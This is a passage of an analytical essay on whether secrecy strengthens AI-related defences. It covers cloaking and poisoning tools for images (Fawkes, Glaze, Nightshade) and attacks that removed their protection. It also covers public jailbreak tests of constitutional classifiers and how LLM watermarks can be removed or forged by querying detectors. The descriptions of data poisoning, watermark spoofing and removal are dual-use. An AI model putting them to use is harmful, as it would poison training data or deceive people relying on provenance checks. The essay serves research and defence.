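Hardening often protects subjects as well as deployers. If a clinic trains a model on the records of its HIV patients, anyone who can show that a man's record was in the data has learned his diagnosis. The same test that might help a woman sue a face recognition company would expose him. A driver is safer in a car that still recognises a stop sign with stickers on it, whoever made the software. Albert and colleagues object to hardening only where the deployment threatens human rights, so they need a way to tell which deployments do.

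Whom a defence serves depends partly on whether it blocks impersonation or dodging. A thief has to impersonate a phone's owner to unlock it, since dodging recognition leaves it locked, so hardening against impersonation serves the owner. On a police watchlist, that kind of hardening may serve subjects too, because a successful impersonation could lead to the arrest of an innocent person. Hardening against dodging, however, threatens the protester who wants to avoid recognition. Developers are unlikely to be able to separate the two cleanly in practice, since a model that has learned to ignore patterned glasses will probably resist both.

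Another objection is that a deployer who leaves a system weak to protect masked protesters also helps masked bank robbers. Al-Maliki and colleagues would like a way to measure the intent behind an attack, but they admit that people disagree about what counts as good and change their minds over time. Judging the deployment instead seems more practical. A bank can explain why it has a camera at its door, and the public can debate whether the police should have one over a public square. Some American cities have banned local police from using face recognition, which protects protesters without weakening the bank's camera. This approach works less well if the police can get the bank's footage and run their own software on it.

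Someone might also object that nobody should have to attack a system to find out how it treats people. Attacks take skill, may be illegal and often produce uncertain results. An auditor with a legal right to inspect the system could search the training files for a photograph or run a lender's model on thousands of test applications. The company could then harden the system against everyone else with much less loss of accountability.

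The reply is that few subjects can count on such a right. Al-Maliki and colleagues recommend attacks mainly when no authority is protecting people's data or the usual remedies have failed, and Kulynych and colleagues designed their tools for companies that refuse to cooperate. Even under a good inspection law, the company would choose which files to hand over. If an outside test found a novelist's nonsense sentence in the model, but the sentence appeared nowhere in those files, the inspector would have a reason to ask for the rest.

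## Does keeping a defence secret make it stronger?

Secrecy can help people protect themselves from somebody else's system, but it doesn't guarantee that a defence will hold. The novelist who hides a nonsense sentence on her website would lose her evidence if the company knew which sentence to delete. But outside researchers have defeated both Fawkes, a 2020 program that alters photographs of faces, and Glaze, a free program released in 2023 that alters pictures of artworks. The same research group at the University of Chicago made both programs and published the code only for Fawkes.

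### How Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade alter a picture

A model compares pictures by their features, the numbers it computes to describe each one. Two photographs of the same person should have similar features even if few of their pixels match. Fawkes, Glaze and a third Chicago tool, Nightshade, search for a change to a picture that people barely notice but that greatly alters its features.

Fawkes is for someone who wants to post photographs of herself without helping a company to recognise her. The company collects the posted pictures, trains a face recognition model on them and later tries to name the person in an ordinary picture, perhaps from a street camera. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, set out to make such a model learn the wrong features. For each photograph x, their program takes a photograph x_T of someone with very different features and solves

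$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\,\Phi(x\oplus\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta|<\rho$$

Φ computes a picture's features, and Dist measures how far apart two sets of features are. δ is the change to the photograph, called a cloak, and ρ limits how visible it can be. In the researchers' illustration, the program alters pictures of the actress Gwyneth Paltrow so that their features move closer to those of the actor Patrick Dempsey. A model trained on the cloaked pictures links her name to the wrong features, so it identifies an uncloaked photograph of her as somebody else. Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes worked more than 95% of the time, and every time against commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. They warned that friends or employers could weaken the protection by posting uncloaked pictures.

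Artists have a different worry. Anyone can take an open image generator, train it further on about twenty pictures by one artist and produce new pictures in that artist's style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, found that Fawkes did little to prevent this. A generator's features describe objects and their positions as well as style, so Fawkes spent much of the permitted change on things that did not matter. Glaze therefore begins by having an image model repaint the work in another style, such as Van Gogh's, with the same subject. It then looks for the change δ that minimises

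$$\big\|\Phi(\Omega(x,T))-\Phi(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2+\alpha\cdot\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(\delta)-p,\;0\big)$$

where x is the artwork, T the other style and Ω(x, T) the repainted version. LPIPS estimates how noticeable the change is to a person, p is the amount allowed, and α sets the penalty for exceeding it. Because both pictures show the same subject, moving the features of one towards the other mostly affects style. In the team's surveys, 93% of artists rated the protection as successful, and 87% still did so when the artist had protected only a quarter of the work she had online.

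*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) targets companies that train general image generators on pictures from the web. It uses almost the same calculation to give a picture of a dog the features of a cat, while the caption still mentions a dog. A generator trained on enough of these pictures draws a cat when someone asks for a dog. When the researchers updated a version of the generator Stable Diffusion with 100,000 new pictures, fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to change what it drew for one word.

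A company that trains from scratch is harder to attack. In tests on a smaller generator, an attack on a word needed about 2 altered pictures for every 100 clean ones related to that word. If the same ratio held for a collection of 600 million pictures, of which 0.047% relate to "fantasy", an attack on that word would take about 5,600 altered pictures. Few artists could supply that many alone. Nightshade therefore needs many users, which makes it hard to keep the tool from the companies it targets.

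### The order of moves

Someone who posts a protected photograph cannot alter the copies that other people have already saved. A company that saved one can choose later how to train its model, using anything researchers have invented in the meantime. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that this advantage makes the protection hopeless in the long run. The tool has to defeat every future model for as long as the person's face stays recognisable, because the company needs only one model that can cope with it.

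"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" describes the contest as a game with many rounds. In each round, people post new pictures altered with the best tool they have, and a facial recognition company adds these to its collection. Suppose that in 2026 the company finds a training method that resists every tool released before 2024. It can then train on the pictures it saved before 2024 and ignore the rest. A better tool released in 2027 would not help anyone whose older pictures are in the collection, so users cannot win an arms race by improving their tools.

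Their experiment used more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. For each of 20 celebrities in turn, they protected all of that person's training pictures and counted how often a model failed to recognise unaltered pictures of them. Against an ordinary model, Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, raised the error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%. When the researchers ran the two tools on other people's faces and trained the model with the results, it recognised the protected celebrities as accurately as everyone else. They also built a detector that could tell altered photographs from ordinary ones almost perfectly.

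A company could also wait for a newer face recognition model. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and failed against MagFace, a model published in March 2021. The Chicago group released an update the following month. The update caused errors every time against the model it was designed to fool, but it also failed against MagFace. If a user had protected half her pictures with the original version and half with the update, even the model the update was designed to fool misidentified her only 6% of the time.

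These results are from 2021, and the experiment was simpler than real use. Only one person at a time used protection, and the pictures came from a curated collection, which may have made the company's task easier. Other choices favoured the user. The pictures were already cropped and aligned, so the tools were not tested against a company's unknown way of preparing them. The researchers also counted only the model's first guess, while a police officer could look through a list of 50.

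Secrecy would have made little difference. Fawkes was open source, but the researchers only needed to run it, as they did with LowKey, which people could use through a website. A company that waits for a better model does not need to know that the tools exist. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention one secret that might help, which is to add randomness that differs for each user. A company could then not learn from one person's pictures how to undo the changes to another's. This would fit Kerckhoffs's principle, since each user would have something like a key. But nobody had designed such a tool, and it would still not protect users against a company that waits for a better model.

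Secrecy helps the company more than the user. She cannot test her pictures against its private model, so she may never learn that the protection has failed. A protester in patterned glasses has one advantage over the user. The police have to choose their model before she walks past the camera, so she can choose her disguise after they do, although she can seldom test it either.

### The dispute over Glaze

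The Chicago group, which calls this work the Glaze Project, made Glaze free but kept its code closed "to raise the bar for adaptive attacks". The secrecy was always partial, because the group had published the formula above and anyone with a suitable computer could download the program and run it on as many pictures as they liked.

Spawning, a company that helps artists opt out of AI training, made an early claim to have defeated Glaze. It reported in *We tested Glaze art cloaking* that this had taken less than an hour. The evidence was weak, because Spawning tested eight works by Salvador Dalí and judged the results by eye. It thought that even the protected pictures produced something like Dalí's style, but Glaze's makers do not promise much protection for styles that a generator already knows. Spawning was also comparing Glaze with its own service.

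In late 2023 another team published an attack called IMPRESS and gave the Glaze group the code. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that when the group ran the code, it had little effect for artists less famous than the historical painters in the generator's training data.

That objection did not apply to the next study, *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, in which Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they trained one generator on 18 protected pictures and another on unprotected pictures, then had both draw the same ten subjects. Five people compared each pair for quality and for likeness to the artist's style. They would prefer the picture from the generator trained on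 protected art about 50% of the time if the protection made no difference, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

The best single method of removing protection had a median of about 40% or slightly higher for each tool. It worked about as well for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%). The method relied on ordinary image software that already existed when the tools came out, so Hönig and colleagues think even unskilled forgers could have defeated the tools from the start.

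The viewers were paid online workers, whereas Glaze's makers had surveyed artists. Hönig and colleagues had also wanted to survey artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that would show the tools' limits. An artist might notice flaws that these viewers missed, but a forger who wants to take an artist's customers only has to satisfy those customers.

Hönig and colleagues ran Mist and Anti-DreamBooth from the original code. Glaze's makers were unable to share theirs, so Hönig's team had to use the finished Windows program without seeing inside it. The makers did share the training script from their own tests, and this revealed a weakness. When Hönig's team used a common script instead, without trying to remove the protection, viewers preferred the picture made from Glaze-protected art 30% of the time, while Glaze's published results had implied 10% at most.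 Artists can't control which script a forger uses, so this weakness mattered to every user. Outsiders might have found it sooner if the makers had published the script with the tool.

Mist's code was public and Glaze's was not, yet the same study defeated both tools about a year after their release. Three tools with different designs are too few to isolate the effect of secrecy, but the comparison gives no sign that closed code made Glaze stronger or kept it useful for longer.

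The outsiders told the makers of all three tools about their findings before publishing them. The Glaze Project confirmed that the attack removed much of the protection in version 1 of Glaze and some of it in version 2.0, but said that it often damaged faces and textured art. The project had first tested its own reconstruction of the attack. After the outsiders sent their code, it acknowledged that the original produced better pictures. The makers of this closed tool learned more about its weaknesses because the outsiders were willing to share their code. Version 2.1 made the attack less effective, though the project says that results vary a good deal between artists.

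The Glaze project mainly disagrees with the study's conclusion, which it takes to be that nobody should release a protective tool that someone might later break. It replies that virus scanners and spam filters are useful even though they don't last forever. But an updated spam filter only has to protect future mail, since old mail no longer needs protecting, whereas a forger can still use pictures saved before Glaze was updated. The project expects artists to treat their pictures again with each new version, but this replaces only the picture on the artist's page, not the forger's copy.

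Hönig and colleagues also warn that an artist who trusts the tool may post work that she would otherwise have kept offline. But posting less can also harm an artist's career. In the survey for the original Glaze paper, 53% of the artists who posted work online had already removed some of it or posted less because of AI copying, or expected to. Of these, 55% thought this would significantly affect their careers. An artist who has to post anyway may gain something from a tool that stops only careless forgers, although the 30% result suggests that Glaze did not reliably stop even those.

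Keeping the code closed did not prevent the next defeat either. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) needed only protected pictures to learn from, which the public tools could produce in any number. It recognised 99.98% of the pictures that Nightshade had altered and did not flag any unaltered ones. It also made the altered pictures usable for training again, and it worked against Glaze. According to the LightShed project's page, people had by then downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times, so there was no realistic way to keep the programs from attackers.

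It might suit some artists if companies could detect altered pictures but not remove the alterations. Nightshade is meant to discourage companies from ignoring requests not to train on a picture, and a company that detects altered pictures and skips them has in effect granted those requests. If the company can remove the alterations, it has no reason to skip the pictures.

The LightShed team restricts its own code, which researchers must request by email. In a University of Cambridge article, team member Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi presents the work as a chance to "co-evolve defenses" with other scientists. Secrecy seems easier to justify here than for Glaze, since artists do not need the attack code to protect their pictures. But it may not have gained artists much time. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general image generators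 defeated six protection schemes in eight case studies and outperformed attacks designed for the purpose. Developers had improved these generators for other reasons. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues expected a patient company to wait for this kind of progress.

### What protection costs an artist

Attackers could study Glaze without much trouble, but many artists could not run it. According to The Glaze Project's *Glaze and Nightshade*, the current version, 2.2, is for Windows. The project sends people with Macs, older computers or non-Nvidia graphics processors to a web version, WebGlaze. Closed code probably makes this worse, because volunteers cannot adapt the program for other machines.

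WebGlaze runs on The Glaze Project's servers, so artists can use it from a phone. It is free but by invitation only, and the project does not plan to open it to the general public. Artists who do not use AI generators can ask for an invitation, usually by direct message on social media.

In the summer of 2024, artists were waiting weeks or even months for access, according to Ars Technica's *Tool preventing AI mimicry cracked; artists wonder what’s next*. The team, mostly volunteers, was receiving hundreds of requests a day and checked that each came from a human artist. It answered the oldest messages first, and anyone who wrote again to ask about a request moved to the back of the queue. These checks ration limited server time, but they don't keep the defence secret, because an attacker with the right computer can download the ordinary version.

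Even with access, treating a large collection takes a long time. Spawning needed 20 minutes per picture on a fast MacBook. At that rate, the 80 million pictures in its opt-out programme would take one machine about 3,000 years. The Glaze paper gives shorter times, 1.2 minutes on a powerful graphics processor and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary Intel processor. The table applies all three speeds to the 80 million pictures and to an artist with 200.

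| Time per picture | 200 pictures | 80 million pictures, one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 minutes (graphics processor) | 4 hours | 183 years |
| 7.3 minutes (Intel processor) | 24 hours | 1,111 years |
| 20 minutes (Spawning's MacBook) | 67 hours | 3,044 years |

Spawning has an interest in making its own service look quick by comparison, and the owner of a huge catalogue would use many machines. For a single artist, the larger burden may be having to repeat the work with every update.

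### Publishing the method but not the weights

Anthropic published the method behind its constitutional classifiers but kept the trained weights private. HaloGuard's developers could then reuse the method. To test the first version, which it reported in early 2025, Anthropic gave outside participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to all ten. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded.

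That prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic trained a more practical version. In an automated test with 10,000 attack prompts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then let the public attack a demonstration of the system for a week. Four people got it to answer all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

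Cunningham and colleagues reported that in 1,700 hours of testing the successor, no attack got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. Because only suspicious exchanges go to the classifier that needs more computing power, the system uses about a fortieth of the computing power of the team's own single-stage version. This largely removes the objection that strong screening costs too much to run.

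None of these testers had the weights, so the results measure the combined effect of the classifiers and their secrecy. Secrecy could make a large difference, since the openly released Meta-SecAlign did much worse once attackers used its weights to search for better wording. Anthropic can also monitor attempts on its classifiers, whereas a forger who wants to defeat Glaze can test attacks privately on their own computer.

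Secrecy therefore seems to have given Anthropic time, which the company can use because it can update its defence after an attack appears. When someone finds a jailbreak, Anthropic can revise its written rules, train a new classifier and replace the old one for every user at once. An artist cannot update the protection on a picture that a forger has already saved. If someone stole the weights, Anthropic could respond in the same way, but the thief could practise attacks in private until the new classifier was ready, and no published test measures how well the old one would withstand them.

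## Can everyone check a watermark without helping forgers?

Anthropic can keep a classifier on its own servers and replace it when someone learns to beat it. A watermark has to work outside the company that made it, in essays and photographs that may have circulated for years, and it is useful only if someone can check for it. The people who most want to check are often teachers, reporters and voters with no connection to the company. In the usual designs, though, anyone who has the secret needed to detect a watermark can also use it to forge one.

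### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, and picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to hide a signal in these choices.

In a version with a secret key, a program uses the key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, making new lists for each position. It then adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token, which makes the model more likely to choose one. A δ of 2 multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 7.4. This has a large effect when several words would do equally well, but little when only one fits. For example, a model that gave "Obama" a 99% probability after "Barack"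 would still choose it at least 93% of the time.

The detector does not need the model. It uses the key to rebuild the lists for each position and counts the green tokens. Someone who wrote the text without knowing the lists would use green tokens about as often as chance predicts, so the detector computes

$$z=\frac{g-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

where T is the number of tokens, g the number that are green and γ the share of the vocabulary on each green list. The top line is the surplus of green tokens over the expected number, and the bottom line is the typical size of a chance deviation.

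With γ at 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 words, each a single token, would have about 50 green words by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector counts 80, z is 30 divided by 6.1, or about 4.9. An unmarked text would score that high about once in two million. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest calling a text watermarked if z is above 4, which would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. The table shows how the result depends on length and later editing.

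| Text | Words | Expected green | Counted green | z | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short paragraph | 50 | 12.5 | 20 | 2.4 | No |
| The example above | 200 | 50 | 80 | 4.9 | Yes |
| Long essay | 800 | 200 | 320 | 9.8 | Yes |
| The example after heavy editing | 200 | 50 | 62 | 2.0 | No |

The first three texts have the same share of green words, 40%, but the short one gives too little evidence of a watermark. In tests with 200-token texts and slightly different settings, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of marked texts. The ones they missed were mostly passages that the model had memorised and repeated almost word for word, where few other words were likely.

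Favouring green words slightly changes what a model writes, so companies have preferred methods that change only the source of the randomness. In a 2022 design by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the key and the preceding tokens give each candidate v a number r_v between 0 and 1, and the program picks the candidate with the highest value of

$$r_v^{\,1/p_v}$$

where p_v is the probability the model gave it. Suppose the model gives "overcast" 60% and "grey" 40%. If their numbers are 0.5 and 0.6, the values are about 0.31 and 0.28, and "overcast" wins. If the second number is 0.7 instead, "grey" wins. Over many positions "overcast" still wins 60% of the time, as it would have without a watermark, but someone with the key can check whether the winners tend to have high numbers.

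Claude's text watermark, a version of Google's SynthID-Text, belongs to the same family. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares it to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players notice no difference, but someone who knows pi could later work out from the moves where they came from.

### What a key or a detector gives away

In all these designs, marking a text and detecting the mark require the same key. Anyone who can rebuild the lists to count green words can also choose green words and so make their own text look like the model's, which is called spoofing. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, point out that a forger could circulate falsely marked texts until nobody trusted the detector. A company could also no longer defend itself against a forged text by showing that it lacks the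 mark, because the forger could have added the mark.

A key fits Kerckhoffs's principle better than trained weights do, because a company can replace a key in a moment. But text already published still has the watermark made with the old key. If that key leaks, forgers can keep using it to produce text that appears to date from before the leak.

The company could instead keep the key and check individual texts for people who ask. Fairoze and colleagues see two problems with this. Someone who wants to know whether a machine wrote a summary of her medical record may not want to send it to the company. And if a court wants to know whether the company's model wrote something harmful, the company is a poor witness because it has a stake in the answer.

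Even a detector that answers only yes or no can help someone remove a watermark, because they can keep editing the text and checking it until the detector no longer finds the mark. The Grover team found the same problem with its detector of machine-written news. Companies have long given this risk as a reason to keep detectors private, but apparently nobody had measured it until Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) did so for four text watermarks in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* The table gives the range of success rates across the four watermarks when an attacker's program rewrote whole texts.

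| What the attacker can see | Mark removed | Mark forged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–95% | 0–0.4% |
| A yes or no for each text | 81–99% | 0.3–1.1% |
| A score for every token | 99.5–100% | 6–79% |

The first row weakens the usual argument for secrecy. An attacker willing to rewrite the whole text rarely needs a detector, and a yes-or-no answer added only 4 to 11 percentage points. Each attempt also uses a query, so a company could reduce this advantage by limiting queries. Forgery, by contrast, often worked with detailed scores but almost never without them. Milis and colleagues found that an exact probability for the whole text is about as revealing as the individual scores, so a detector that reports a confidence level reveals much more than one that reports only a verdict.

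Keeping the detector secret does not rule out forgery either, because attackers can try to learn the watermark's pattern from a large collection of marked texts. In the same study, this attack worked on most texts when the watermark depended on the two preceding tokens, but on at most 3% when it depended on three. The watermark's design may therefore matter as much as who can query the detector.

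Milis and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, propose a compromise with two keys. For each token, the program uses one key or the other at random. The company publishes one key, so that anyone can run a detector on their own computer, and keeps the other. In an untouched text the two halves of the mark should be about equally strong. The company therefore computes

$$\mathbf{T}=S_{\text{pub}}-S_{\text{priv}}$$

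where S_pub and S_priv are the total scores under the public and private keys. A forger who knows only the public key raises S_pub and leaves S_priv where it was, and the company can see the imbalance.

This worked well against attackers who did not know about the second test, but less well against those who did. The most successful careful forger fooled the public detector 99.9% of the time and got past both the company's private tests 44.7% of the time. Milis and colleagues conclude that the added risk is real but limited, and that detection "could therefore be public". That conclusion is about the risk to the company. A newspaper with only the public key would have accepted nearly all of those forgeries. To find them, it would have to ask the company, which would again be judging whether its own model wrote the text.

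### Signing with one key and checking with another

Cryptographers have a standard way to let everyone check a message that only one person can write. The writer signs the message with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which lets anyone verify the signature but does not help them forge one.

Fairoze, Garg and colleagues built a text watermark on this principle. The model first writes a stretch of text, t, in the ordinary way. The program then computes a string of bits

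$$c = H_2(t)\oplus \mathrm{Encode}\big(\mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(H_1(t))\big)$$

H₁ and H₂ are hash functions, which turn any text into a short string of bits that changes unpredictably if the text changes. Sign makes a signature with the private key sk, and Encode adds extra bits that let a reader correct some errors. The operation ⊕ combines the two strings so that the result looks random.

The program hides c in the text that follows, one bit at a time. For each bit, it has the model write a few tokens, hashes them to get a single bit, and has the model try different tokens until that bit is right. This takes about two attempts on average. To check a text, a reader repeats the hashes, collects the hidden bits and verifies the signature with the public key. The reader needs no secret and does not have to show the text to anyone.

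The scheme protects against forgery much better than against editing. A reader can verify the signature only if a long enough stretch of the text survives unchanged. A compact signature takes about 384 bits, so if each bit needed five tokens, the mark would fill 1,920 tokens, or several pages, before any spare bits were added. A short email could not hold it, and an editor who changed a word in every paragraph of an article would probably destroy it. Fairoze and colleagues chose this weaker robustness deliberately, citing a proof that no watermark can, in general, survive every rewriting that keeps the meaning.

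One difficulty is that surviving edits and resisting forgery are partly opposed aims. A signature is secure because any change to the message breaks it, whereas a useful watermark has to survive changes. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that if someone altered 200 tokens of a fully green 1,000-token text in the most damaging way possible, with half the vocabulary on each green list, z would still be about 6.3. This helps a teacher whose student has changed some words, but such a mark would also survive the change of one name. Someone could take a genuine, marked paragraph about one politician, put in another's name and correctly report that the detector finds the company's mark.

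### What nobody has yet built

The conflict is sharper for pictures, because people constantly resize and compress them. In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that is robust, unforgeable and publicly detectable, and found that no existing method is all three. A robust mark survives ordinary changes such as compression. An unforgeable mark can come only from the holder of the secret key. Anyone can check a publicly detectable mark as often as they like, using a detector that contains no secrets.

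C2PA, an industry standard for labelling files, comes close to letting everyone check a file without helping forgers. It attaches a signed note about the file's origin, which anyone can verify but only the signer can create. But the note is not part of the image itself, so a screenshot loses it, and many websites remove it. Invisible watermarks such as SynthID survive both, but their owners restrict access to the detector.

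One might try hiding a signature of the picture inside the picture. This fails at first because hiding the signature changes the picture, so the signature no longer matches. The researchers' solution is to sign a summary instead. A model computes the picture's features, e = Embed(x), much as Fawkes and Glaze do. The program signs those features and hides both the signature and the features in the picture:

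$$x'=\mathrm{Encode}\big(x,\;\mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(e)\,\Vert\, e\big)$$

where x is the original picture, x′ the marked one, and ∥ joins two strings of data. A checker extracts the hidden signature and features, and makes two tests. The public key must confirm the signature, and the features of the picture in front of her must be close to the signed ones. Compressing the picture hardly changes its features, so it passes. A different picture with a copied signature should fail, because its features differ.

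Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues proved that this scheme would have all three properties if its parts were good enough. Existing signatures are good enough, and the researchers think engineers can solve the problem of fitting the data into a picture. The published method they cite for hiding data in pictures holds about 200 bits, which is less than the signature alone needs. The program could instead hide a short reference to a database, but then nobody could check a picture while the database was offline.

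The missing part is the model that computes the features. The public would need a copy, so a forger could get one too and alter a fake picture until its features matched the signed ones. The altered picture would be an adversarial example, as described at the start, aimed at the watermark checker. The team tested leading models on pairs of pictures, some of the same image and some of different images. One of the best models scored 0.986, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. After an attack that shifted each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255, it scored 0.057, meaning it nearly always got the comparison backwards.

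Apple had a similar experience in 2021, when it put a feature model on customers' devices as part of a system for finding images of child abuse. Researchers soon made unrelated pictures match. The watermarking scheme therefore needs a feature model that resists attackers who can study every part of it, which researchers working on adversarial training have been trying to build for years. Better models resisted attack somewhat better, so general progress may help, but the trend was weak. Even the finished scheme would only stop forgery. Someone might still destroy the mark deliberately, because the scheme's definition of robustness covers only ordinary changes.

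### Models with open weights

All these methods depend on the company that wants the mark also running the model. With open weights, the user runs it. The green-list program and Claude's method both work while the model is choosing tokens, so a user who controls that step can leave the watermark out. SynthID for images has the same limitation. A separate encoder adds the mark to a finished picture, and someone who generates pictures on her own computer can choose not to run it.

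Researchers have therefore tried to put the mark into the weights, so that the model produces marked text however its user runs it. The usual approach is to train a second model, the student, to imitate an ordinary watermarked model, the teacher. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMarkX*, found that the student learns the pattern imperfectly, while the detector still tests for the original. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, detection fell from 0.99 for the teacher to 0.84 for the student. Their method, OpenMark, trains the pattern and the student together, so that the student can learn the pattern and the detector tests for what the student actually produces.

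They also trained the student so that later changes to its weights would damage the mark less. People who train an open model further, for example to answer questions about a firm's products, can weaken its mark by accident. The table gives the share of marked texts that the detector found. The second row is for an equal mix of the marked model and an unmarked one.

| State of the model | OpenMark | Best earlier method | Unmarked texts wrongly flagged |
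|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 92% | – | 1% |
| After merging with an unmarked model | 57% | 34% | 5% |
| After 300 steps of further training | 70% | 48% | 5% |
| After 1,500 steps of further training | 37% | 23% | 5% |

These improvements still fall well short of what a teacher would need. Requiring z to exceed 4 wrongly flags 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. A detector with a 5% false positive rate would flag 50 of every 1,000 honest essays and, after 1,500 steps, still miss most of the marked ones. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

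*OpenStamp* (2026) puts the mark in the unembedding layer, the last layer of the model, which turns its internal numbers into a score for each token. It reports better detection than earlier methods, including after paraphrasing and further training, but leaves statistical guarantees to future work, so a user would find it hard to know how often the detector mistakes human writing for a model's. *MarkTune* (2025) rewards a model during training for a strong mark and penalises it for poor writing, and comes close to the quality of watermarks that a company adds while the model runs. It builds on a method called GaussMark, whose test, according to Xue and colleagues, requires the user's original prompt, which a teacher checking an essay usually doesn't have.

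Releasing a model's weights also does not let everyone check for its watermark. In OpenMark, the model's owner keeps the key and the detector, partly because a user with both could see what to undo to remove the watermark. People can also choose models without watermarks. Many of these are already on people's computers, and the models' owners cannot recall them.

### How Google opened its detector

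Google announced SynthID for images in August 2023. It had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025, and more than 100 billion images and videos, along with 60,000 years of audio, by May 2026, according to Rijo. Access to the SynthID Detector portal grew much more slowly. For more than a year, only selected testers could use the early version, which *Google's AI content detector now available to the public* (Kitson, 2026) describes as a tool for media professionals. Google opened the portal to everyone on October 7, 2026.

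Before then, people could ask Google's Gemini app about marks from Google's tools, or use OpenAI's website for marks from OpenAI's. The portal reads marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao in one place, and Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that Apple's will follow "soon". Google told Simons that people can't check files without signing in to a Google, Apple or OpenAI account.

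The portal accepts images, video and audio but not text. Its daily limits and ban on bulk checks make sense as security, since *SynthID-Image* lists query limits among the ways to protect a detector. These restrictions slow down anyone testing many altered copies of an image but do little against someone who needs to check only a few. For images, the portal shows only whether it found a mark, which should help forgers less than a score would, if the findings about text also hold for images.

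The engineers who built SynthID expected detectors to check most of what people share on the web, through social networks and search engines. The portal's terms rule out that use, so a small social network would need its own agreement with Google. A reporter with a confidential photograph may also worry about privacy, because Google deletes an uploaded file after giving the result but keeps a signature of it for 24 hours.

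"Watermark not detected" does not mean that a photograph is real. It may, for example, have been made with a company's AI tool before that company adopted the system. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the suspicious photographs that reach a newsroom are AI-generated, 40% of those come from companies that use SynthID, and the portal finds 90% of their marks. If the portal finds no mark in a photograph, the chance that it is AI-generated falls only from 50% to 39%.

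A positive result is much stronger evidence, though false alarms do occur very rarely, according to the portal's guidance. Google's researchers reported that a version for partner companies found 99.72% of marks after various changes to the pictures and wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked pictures. The portal's terms and guidance give no such figures for the portal. A real photograph can also carry a genuine mark if someone brightened the sky with an editing tool that adds one, and a politician could point to that mark to dismiss the photograph.

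### Who can mark, who can read and who holds the key

Opening a detector to the public gives people one kind of access but doesn't change the others. The table lists each kind separately for the main systems.

| System | Who can apply the mark | Who can read it | Who controls the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID for pictures, video and audio | Google and its partners | Anyone with an account, a limited number of times a day | Google controls the portal's detector |
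| Google's open-source text watermark | Any developer | Whoever the developer allows | The developer who chose the key |
| Claude's text watermark | Anthropic | Approved organisations | Anthropic |
| Claude's signed notes on files | Anthropic | Anyone | Anthropic holds the private key |
| OpenMark | Anyone who runs the marked model | The model's owner | The model's owner |
| Two-key text watermark (proposed) | The company | Anyone, for the public half | The company, for the private half |

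Claude's two marks show the conflict between the three properties. Anthropic says in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that Claude attaches C2PA notes to files such as pictures and that anyone can check them with a free tool. Anthropic can allow this because reading a signed note does not help anyone forge one. However, re-saving the file may remove the note. The text watermark stays in the words when someone copies them, but Anthropic restricts the detector to a private preview. Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people cannot test for the mark.

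The preview is open to regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups in the EU, partly because of commitments under EU rules. It is also open to some businesses that have to check their own output. Anthropic plans to widen access but gives no date.

This leaves out some of the people with most at stake. A university can apply to use the detector, but a student it accuses of using Claude has to rely on the university's result. That result would not settle whether she wrote the essay herself. The detector could find no watermark because she used another company's model, which Claude's key cannot detect. It could also find a watermark throughout an essay that she wrote in Portuguese and asked Claude to translate, because Claude chose every word of the English version.

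## Do access limits keep attackers out and reach the defenders in need?

Anthropic can choose who checks for Claude's watermark because nobody else has the key. It has less control over who gets a model like Mythos, because another company can train a similar model and publish the weights. The value of limiting access to such a model therefore depends on how soon that happens and what defenders have done by then.

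### How far behind open models are

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model that the public could use. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this from an index that puts models from different years on one scale. In symbols, the lag on date t is

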